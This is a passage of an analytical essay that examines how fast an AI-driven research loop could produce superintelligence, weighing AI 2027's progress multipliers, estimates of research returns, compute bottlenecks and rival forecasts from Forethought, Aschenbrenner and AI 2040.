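The total is about 0.85 years, or ten months. These results are close to the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The one visible difference is between 0.40 years here and 0.3 in theirs. Their simulation includes a 15 percent chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, which lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4 and the calendar time from 0.40 years to 0.34.

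Each step takes less calendar time than the last because the effective multiplier grows faster than the human-only time. The human-only time grows about 5-fold from each step to the next, while the effective multiplier grows 6-fold from the first step to the second and 9-fold from the second to the third. The step to superintelligence takes less than a fifth of the total calendar time, even though it accounts for four fifths of the human-only time.

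The simulation's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to after 2100. The 13-month gap is longer than the sum of the three median steps because each step has a long upper tail, and medians of such distributions do not add. In the story, the takeoff takes nine months, from March to December 2027. Lifland told Filan that making it twice as fast or slow would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the forecast mainly influenced how the milestones were spaced.

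### How much can the multipliers change?

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not publish results for other multipliers, but the formula makes them easy to calculate. The table keeps the human-only times at 4, 19 and 95 years.

| Multipliers | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, as in the forecast | 0.85 years |
| The same, with a ceiling of 1,000 | 0.86 years |
| Ceiling of 250 | 1.1 years |
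| Ceiling of 100 | 1.7 years |
| Every multiplier halved | 1.7 years |
| No rise until the company reaches the next milestone | 1.9 years |
| Ceiling of 25 | 5 years |
| Square root of every multiplier (2.2, 5, 16 and 45) | 7 years |
| Ceiling of 10 | 12 years |
| Multiplier stays at 5 | 24 years |

Capping the multiplier at 1,000 lengthens the takeoff by about three days, which supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's remark that the story would go much the same if the multiplier levelled off there. Even a cap of 250 adds less than three months. The highest multipliers in the scenario, which also have the least evidence behind them, have almost no effect on the length of takeoff.

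The multiplier's rise from 25 to about 100 matters far more. Someone who accepted the estimate of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, but doubted that better research taste would raise it further, would get a takeoff of five years. The 95 human-only years before superintelligence would take up 3.8 calendar years of that. An error in the 95-year estimate has little effect on the takeoff's length at a high multiplier, but a dominant effect at a low one.

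Moderate errors in the multipliers change the length of the takeoff less. Halving the 25 and leaving the others unchanged adds nearly four months. Halving only the 5 adds nearly three months, only the 250 adds two months, and only the 2,000 adds about two weeks. The evidence behind the 25 was compatible with anything from 10 to 50. If the 250 and the 2,000 change in proportion to it, that range gives takeoffs from six and a half months to a little under two years.

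The forecast of roughly a year is robust to errors of a factor of two, but it depends heavily on the multiplier continuing to rise after AI passes the best human researchers. Without the factors that Kokotajlo and Lifland took from their survey of eight researchers, the multiplier would stop at 10 and the takeoff would last about 12 years.

How the multiplier rises between milestones also matters, though less. If it rose only when the company reached the next milestone, the takeoff would take 1.9 years instead of 0.85. That could happen if the company had to finish a long training run before benefiting from its discoveries. The choice among smooth curves hardly matters. For example, interpolating the part of the multiplier above 1, as Lifland and Jurkovic intended to do in their own forecast, lengthens the step to a superhuman AI researcher from 0.40 years to 0.41.

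### Work that stays slow

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman doubted that a company could compress more than a century of research into a few years. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. Newman pointed out that AI research includes many activities besides experiments, such as collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. Speedups of hundreds or thousands of times would require AI to accelerate almost all of these activities.

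Leaving even a small share of the work at human speed would make the takeoff much longer. If 1 percent of the 118 years of human-only work stayed at that speed, it alone would take 1.2 years and the whole takeoff about 2. If 10 percent did, the takeoff would last more than 12 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. They argued that the speed of today's tasks does not limit the speed of research, because AI can also change which tasks are worth doing. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed that up, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress. Newman replied that research is not simply the product of two factors, and that not every bottleneck has such a convenient workaround.

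Ryan Greenblatt gave a different answer in the comments. He argued that the milestones refer to an AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform humans at whatever task would otherwise hold the research back. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the objection based on Amdahl's law. But milestones that require such broad ability should take longer to reach, so Newman now doubted the human-only times instead. Newman was also still unsure whether AI could get such large speedups from nearly fixed supplies of compute and outside data.

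Greenblatt's reply is right about the definitions, but it doesn't by itself imply a faster takeoff. It moves the difficulty from the multiplier to the human-only time. The formula depends only on the ratio between the two, so doubling every human-only time has the same effect as halving every multiplier. If the step to a superhuman AI researcher would take humans alone 10 years, the upper end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval, the takeoff would last about a year and a half. Greenblatt thought the human-only times and the multipliers were both too high, the multipliers more so. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he said he expected a somewhat slower takeoff on balance, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

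### What the simulation left out

Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty about the multipliers and growth in compute among the things they lacked time to model.

Adding uncertainty about the multipliers would widen the forecast in both directions. Tripling every multiplier would shorten the takeoff in the formula from ten months to a little over three, and cutting every multiplier to a third would lengthen it to two and a half years. Higher multipliers can shorten the takeoff by at most ten months, but lower ones can add decades, especially if the multiplier stops rising early. Leaving out this uncertainty therefore understates the chance of a slow takeoff more than the chance of a fast one.

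Leaving out growth in compute makes the forecast slower than it should be. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year through December 2027, so a company in a ten-month takeoff would end it with nearly three times the chips it started with. That gain is useful but modest compared with a multiplier that rises from 5 to 2,000. The omission matters much more in the slow runs of the simulation, where a company spends decades looking for better algorithms without adding any chips. Real companies would keep building data centers during those decades. The AI Futures Project later noted that this omission made the forecast too "binary", with too many takeoffs that were very fast or very slow. For this reason, the 10 percent chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100 is probably too high.

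Correcting both omissions would probably shift probability toward takeoffs of roughly two to ten years. More compute mostly shortens the very slow takeoffs, and uncertain multipliers would lengthen some of the fast ones to several years. In the published forecast, the two-to-ten-year range is a fairly narrow gap between an explosion and a stall.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch for estimates. The forecasters expected both of the steps they considered to take longer.

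| Estimate | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1), four forecasters |
| Calendar time, superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.3 years (0.04 to about 5.6) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1), three forecasters |
| Human-only time for that same step | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27), three forecasters |

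FutureSearch expected humans working alone to reach a superintelligent AI researcher sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but expected it to take more than three times as long as they did with AI's help, so the disagreement must be about the speedup. Dividing FutureSearch's 11.5 human-only years by one calendar year gives an effective multiplier of about 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast has an effective multiplier of 64, and their step begins at 25. The estimate of 12 is rough because it is a ratio of two medians from three people, who may have estimated the calendar time directly without thinking about a multiplier. Still, these professional forecasters expected AI to help much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

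They also expected the superhuman coder itself to arrive later. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median as 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland. One of Schwarz's reasons could also apply to takeoff. If a software task takes a person six months, researchers training an AI to do it may need about that long to create training data or check the AI's work. This would slow the first part of takeoff more than the rest, since a superhuman AI researcher could do much of the checking at 30 times human speed.

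FutureSearch's forecasters considered a very slow step to a superintelligent AI researcher less likely than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, putting the slow end at 2.1 years instead of 5.6. They gave no estimate for the step to superintelligence, where a low multiplier would add the most time. That step would take 95 years if only humans did the research, so at 12x it would take about eight calendar years.

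## Can the research loop keep itself going?

A one-year takeoff needs more than a large speedup at the start. Companies find the easier software improvements first, so AI has to add research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder. The returns parameter r compares these two rates.

### Why 1 is the dividing line

r counts the doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so an r of 2 means that doubling the effort quadruples the efficiency. Put the other way round, doubling software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times the cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

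Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows too. With software that is twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they get through twice as much research in a month. Dividing the growth in the work by the growth in the workforce gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

When r = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so progress continues at a steady pace. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

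| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 15 months | 2 days |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | 8 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | 7 years |

Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 15 months at r = 4, and within about four and a half years at r = 1.2. Real software has limits, so r has to fall at some point. Forethought guesses that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI takes over the research, and lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at that limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those orders of magnitude, when software is 10 to 460 times more efficient, whereas if it starts at 4, it stays above 1 for three quarters of them.

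The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If they duplicate each other's work, the exponent shrinks towards zero and progress speeds up or slows down more gradually, though r = 1 still separates acceleration from slowdown. At r = 4, halving the exponent would stretch the ten doublings from 15 months to 24.

Even if r is below 1, the loop can compress years of research into little more than one before progress slows to its old pace. Suppose software efficiency used to double every six months, full automation makes research 8 times as fast (Forethought's median), and r is 0.7. The first doubling takes about three weeks. Each later doubling takes longer, and after seven doublings progress is back to its old pace. Those seven doublings take 15 months instead of three and a half years.

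### Estimates from 4 down to 0.3

r can be calculated from Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of how long the research would take humans alone, though they did not measure it. In those estimates, cumulative effort grows from 10 years to 15 between AI that matches a company's median researcher and a superhuman AI researcher, which is about 0.6 of a doubling. Research gets about 5 times as fast over the same stretch, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4. If humans needed ten more years instead of five, r would be 2.3.

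The same arithmetic gives lower values for their later milestones, about 2.8 on the way to a superintelligent AI researcher and 1.6 from there to superintelligence. So the loop in *AI 2027* weakens over time, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, but the value stays above 1.

Tom Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, and he later lowered it to 1.2. Forethought's 2025 simulation, which he built with Tom Houlden, uses a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simulation, there is about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the initial speedup and, by a rough calculation, about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

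The historical evidence is thin. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, starts just above the dividing line of 1, but the intervals for the other two fields include values well below it.

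Counting papers misses ideas that come from neighbouring fields. Language models, for instance, use "residual connections", which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, built from OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers since late 2022. In continuous annual growth rates, algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. With a weight of two thirds on compute, based on its share of research spending, this gives

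r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This measure leaves out academic research, where people and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including it would raise r.

A bigger problem with applying any of these figures to a software explosion is that they describe a period when labour and compute grew together, whereas in the explosion only labour grows. If labour has a weight of one third in research, doubling it counts for only a third of a doubling in effort. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them between about 0.3 and 0.6. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, the paper-based estimates would instead run from about 0.7 to just over 1.

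| Estimate | r | Adjusted for fixed compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | about 4, or 2.3 in their slower case | Yes, through the multipliers |
| Forethought | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill, from papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | No |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | No |
| Ho and Whitfill, both methods | 0.3 to 0.6 | Yes |

Chan and colleagues calculated from the paper-based estimates of r that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed the loop. Their calculation also depends on how much extra researchers raise the rate of progress, and the fitted exponent implies that doubling the researchers multiplies that rate by about 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call exponents like this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its parts. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would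 take nearly two years if doubling the workforce only doubled the rate of progress, and almost four if the rate rose with the square root of the workforce.

### New capabilities or cheaper old ones

Forethought lowers its historical estimates to allow for scarce compute and raises them because AI researchers become smarter as well as more numerous. Davidson disagrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly about how large the increase should be.

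Most estimates of software progress measure how much less compute new methods need to match an old ability, such as how much less the methods of 2025 need to match the best AI of 2015. Another measure is how much more compute the methods of 2015 would need to match the best AI of 2025. That number is probably larger, because old methods may scale badly towards abilities they were not designed for. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to how Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best computer programs. Davidson doubles r to account for new capabilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is far too little.

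An estimate that treats better AI as merely more AI misses something, because a thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have. But it's hard to turn this into a number. If the methods of 2015 could never match a system from 2025, the ratio between them is infinite, which doesn't measure how much faster the newer system does research. The correction could even lower r rather than raise it. Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence, if anyone could measure it, has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

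Kokotajlo and Lifland's r avoids the units problem because it counts doublings of research speed. But it depends on a survey of eight people and a guess of five years. It restates their forecast, so it can't be evidence for that forecast.

### Can labour replace compute?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known case against the loop in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025. Earlier work at Epoch had found a software explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett think this assumption is probably wrong, because research probably also needs data from experiments, but they call their evidence weak and don't rule out an explosion. They point out that AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress of the software fields Epoch had studied, each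 at 3x to 4x a year. They also note that decades of better programming tools have automated much of the coding in research without any explosion.

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise Erdil and Barnett's view as an r that is "probably below or near 1" once experiments and data are counted. Erdil and Barnett give no value for r. Their argument is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

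The elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. A taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road, so its elasticity is zero, and hiring more drivers without buying cars does not increase its output. With an elasticity above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute. Below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps the speed of research, however many AI researchers the company runs. The square-root formula has an elasticity of 1, so more labour always speeds up research, but less than proportionally.

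Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they use an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, they argue, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, an elasticity of σ caps the progress multiplier at 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). For each multiplier in *AI 2027*, the table shows the elasticity it would need and how long takeoff would last if the multiplier could rise no further. The takeoff times are based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of how long the research would take humans alone.

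| Elasticity | Highest possible multiplier | Length of takeoff with that cap |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.70 | 5 | 24 years |
| about 0.82 | 25 | 5 years |
| about 0.89 | 250 | 1.1 years |
| about 0.92 | 2,000 | 0.85 years |

Whether takeoff lasts five years or one depends on the difference between 0.82 and 0.89. No existing study of any industry is precise enough to distinguish between these values, let alone show whether its results apply to AI research.

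#### The attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity directly from data on AI companies. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could see how strongly the companies' compute per employee responded.

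In their baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The two would then be good substitutes, and a software explosion would need only an r above 1, with no deduction for fixed compute.

Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and that these take more compute as the models grow. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the taxi firm's value. With an elasticity below 1, the loop could explode only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers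 alone would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

So the same 27 observations support either conclusion, depending on the model. The most important data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later Epoch estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would distort both results only if the true ratio changed over the decade, because the regression absorbs a constant error.

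Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, so I would not change my view much in either direction because of either number.

#### Are small experiments enough?

The two models differ on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't resolve this difference, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. A company that uses its gains to train effectively bigger models can therefore run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

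Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that the number of near-frontier experiments can't be the binding constraint on algorithmic progress. Over the ten years before the paper, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Researchers can also learn from experiments far below frontier size, and abundant AI labour would make them better at doing so.

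He also gives several reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. It comes from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and a software explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. It measures the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days. A reader added in the comments that experiment compute had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, the extra compute should have stopped helping long ago.

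This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because training compute was growing fast in those years and some algorithms help only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x at small scale. It also works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they catch up with the available training compute, and capabilities then stop improving until the company gets more chips. In that case, historical estimates of r would be too high for a company whose hardware isn't growing.

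Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year. He expects compute bottlenecks to matter little early on and possibly a great deal later. His view seems about right to me given the arguments, and it makes a one-year takeoff to superintelligence possible but less likely than not.

### Amdahl's law and better experiments

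The same worry applies to any work that AI fails to speed up. Under Amdahl's law, if a share s of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can go at most 1/s times as fast. A task that takes 10 percent of researchers' time and can't be accelerated would limit the progress multiplier to 10.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that better experiments would speed up progress. If running experiments takes half of the time and everything else becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2x. If the company also learns 3.25 times as much from each experiment, which is the gain from research taste in their survey, the speedup rises to 6.5x. To reach 250x in this example, the company would have to learn 125 times as much from each experiment.

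A company that chooses its experiments better needs fewer of them, so it spends less time on any slow step that it repeats for every experiment. Better choices help much less with steps that come once per model, such as frontier training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. A company that took three months to train each model from scratch would get four generations a year, however good its ideas were.

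A company can also get around this by improving one model after its main training run, or by using more efficient algorithms to shorten the next run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get progressively faster. But if a company's training methods become twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but not both. When Forethought's later simulation assumed that companies use part of their progress to shorten training runs, its broad conclusions held: more than three years of progress in one year is likely, and more than ten is possible.

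The same limit can appear inside the software. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's compute use, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that process eventually needed no compute, the model would be only twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", which looks like the start of an explosion and then stalls. Spurts seem most likely where AI can easily check its own results, such as in making existing models run faster. Some of those gains are tightly limited. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

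Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply therefore refutes the simple version of the objection, in which today's division of time fixes the maximum speed, but it doesn't show that AI can remove every bottleneck quickly enough for a multiplier in the hundreds.

### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

All of these arguments concern a loop in which AI already does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (first released in July 2026 and revised in September) examines the current loop, which still includes people. It considers whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. This is a lower bar than an intelligence explosion, and the acceleration need not last.

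The test multiplies three quantities. The first is the return to research, the counterpart of r. The nine economists put it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about 3x a year. The second is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The third is how much each extra point raises research effort.

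With a return of 1, research effort has to triple each time algorithmic efficiency triples to keep the pace steady. Spread over 7 points, that means about 15 percent more effort per point. If effort rises by more than this per point, progress accelerates by itself.

To compare this with experience, the economists used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI had no effect on productivity at the start and made Anthropic's staff 4 times as productive by the end, a figure from the company's own survey. That is a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, so the loop had a little under 60 percent of the strength it needed.

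Even that is probably too high for the whole period. The economists think 4x is very likely an overestimate, and it measures people's productivity, whereas the loop depends on research output. Taking the square root to convert productivity to output gives a multiplier of 2, or about 4 percent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch estimated in 2026 that algorithmic progress, including both pretraining and post-training, was 10x a year. If research inputs still grew 3x a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent per point, so the 9 percent would exceed it. But inputs may have grown faster than 3x, which would mean a lower return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

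An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the effect has changed recently. If the last four points had together doubled productivity, each would have raised it by 19 percent, well above the threshold. The economists think the effect per point is rising, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who led the work, call the calibration "very loose". They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and by testing how much more research their teams get done with each new model.

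Data may limit which fields speed up. An AI system can test a faster training method within hours and learn from the result, but in fields such as biology the feedback is slower and costs more. AI could then improve quickly at AI research, coding and mathematics while improving at other work at roughly the old pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that skill at AI research would mostly carry over to other fields, so such uneven progress would lengthen their last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence.

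A software loop too weak to sustain itself could still help accelerate progress. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and those improve AI further. This wider loop relieves the compute bottleneck, but it has to wait for factories, power plants and data centres to be built. It could therefore speed up progress over several years but could hardly produce a takeoff in ten months.

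## Which other scenarios depend on this loop, and which do without it?

Without the research loop, the takeoff in AI 2027 would almost disappear, because humans working alone on fixed hardware would need 118 years to do what OpenBrain's AI does in about ten months. Other forecasts depend on the loop much less, and some that agree about its effect reach that conclusion from quite different numbers.

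### A decade of progress in a year

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the best-known forecast of this kind before AI 2027, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each growing roughly threefold a year, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents. By his estimate, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027 would make human-level AI "strikingly plausible".

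The loop starts only after that point. Automated researchers are then supposed to make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year, a progress multiplier of 10. At the usual half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, also half an order of magnitude a year, effective compute rises by 5.5 orders of magnitude in that year instead of 1, an overall speedup of 5.5x.

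Aschenbrenner takes the decade's worth of progress from a trend, but his claim that it could happen in one year depends on his judgment of how much research a huge AI workforce could do. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he expects that after a few more years of compute growth, there could be as many as 100 million human-equivalent AI researchers. He considers several bottlenecks, including scarce compute for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate and ideas that get harder to find. On compute, he argues that automated researchers would waste much less of it. He thinks the bottlenecks rule out an overnight intelligence explosion and might delay the start by a year or two, but would not prevent one lasting about a year.

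A multiplier of 10 is fairly cautious for a workforce of 100 million. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, that would be a 100,000-fold increase in labour, which gives a multiplier of about 300 under the square-root formula. Even if fixed compute imposes a ceiling, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.78 would be enough for a multiplier of 10. That is above the manufacturing figure of 0.7 but well below the 0.89 required for AI 2027's multiplier of 250.

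Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both forecast a takeoff of about a year, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland's arithmetic gives 12 years with a multiplier that stops at 10. This is because they assume different amounts of research are needed. Aschenbrenner believes that a decade of ordinary algorithmic progress would separate human-level AI from vastly superhuman AI, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland put more than a century of human research between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. These estimates are closer than they look, since research staff and compute grew quickly during the years behind Aschenbrenner's trend, while Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the human researchers' supply of chips stays fixed. Still, the forecasts' agreement on the length of takeoff shouldn't count as confirmation of either multiplier.

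Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI in 2027 doesn't depend on the loop, because it follows from existing trends alone. Without the loop, though, effective compute would then take five and a half years, instead of one, to grow by 5.5 orders of magnitude, assuming companies could keep tripling their compute every year. This would delay superintelligence from about 2028 to the early 2030s, which would give people much more time to prepare but lead to a similar future.

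### The loop as a probability

Aschenbrenner treats the explosion as the default outcome. Forethought estimates that once AI can do all of AI research, there is about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they will compress more than ten years into less than one.

These are years of total progress, from compute and software together, and Forethought counts each as a tenfold increase in effective compute. Aschenbrenner's decade includes only algorithmic progress, at half an order of magnitude a year, so it equals five of Forethought's years. His main forecast therefore falls between the two thresholds, and Forethought's odds of progress that fast must lie between 20 and 60 percent. The unconditional odds are lower, since AI might not automate the research.

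The simulation gives equal weight to every doubling within each parameter's range, so its results depend on where the ranges start and end. With Forethought's range for r, which starts at 0.4, the loop has a 58 percent chance of accelerating. Starting the range at 0.2 would lower that chance to 44 percent. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between these two starting points, so "about 60 percent" is a careful statement of Forethought's judgment rather than a finding from the simulation.

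In Forethought's work, an intelligence explosion could still happen without the software loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, the design of chips, and the production of chips. The two hardware loops start more slowly than the software loop, but a shortage of compute can't stop them in the same way, because they produce compute.

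Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends even less on the software loop. It lists challenges that advanced AI would bring, including new weapons, seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. In an intelligence explosion, new challenges would arrive before institutions had dealt with earlier ones. Most of them would still arrive if progress were slower, but governments would have longer to work on each.

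### Holding the loop back by agreement

Four of the five writers of *AI 2027* published *AI 2040* with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt in July 2026, through the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* presents a recommendation, which they call Plan A, as a story. They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they offer its later effects as predictions. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project explained at the scenario's launch that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

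The loop therefore matters in AI 2040 mainly as a threat. Fear of it leads the two governments to cooperate, and most of the plan's measures are meant to stop anyone from starting it. Companies may keep looking for better algorithms, but they have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Each country also puts its data centres where the other could destroy them.

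Yet world output in the story still grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the middle of the decade. More chips and robots, and wider use of AI that already matches top experts, produce this growth without a software explosion. So the AI Futures Project expects enormous economic change even without the research loop, but it expects superintelligence within months only with the loop.

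The growth in chips means that the later the deal collapsed, the faster an intelligence explosion would be. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal halts software progress around 2030 while the stock of compute keeps growing, by about 100x by 2033 and another 100x by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast as in 2030 and could be over within a day.

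The 5x estimate is plausible and even a little conservative. Ten times the chips would run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments, so research would go 10 times as fast if no work were duplicated. The figure for 2040 is much less certain because it applies the estimate four times. The AI Futures Project's range for compute growth after 2034 would alone put the speedup anywhere from about 240x to 1,600x. Extra chips also can't shorten every step. If steps that can't be shortened took up 1 percent of the original year, they would still last three and a half days, and the whole explosion would last more than four. Four days would be only slightly better than one for a government trying to detect a violation and respond.

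By the same calculation, the plan's risk depends on one's view of the loop. If a software explosion would happen by default, a failed deal that makes it faster does little extra harm. But if scarce compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, as Erdil and Barnett suspect, then a decade of building data centres removes that obstacle and could create the danger the plan was meant to avoid. Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments hold hardware fixed at first and allow slow progress in software, partly because they could switch to building chips later, whereas dismantling data centres would be very hard. It concedes that extra compute might allow AI that is easier to oversee, and is unsure which arrangement is safer.

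There may not be time for either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the deal in AI 2040, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

### When institutions set the pace

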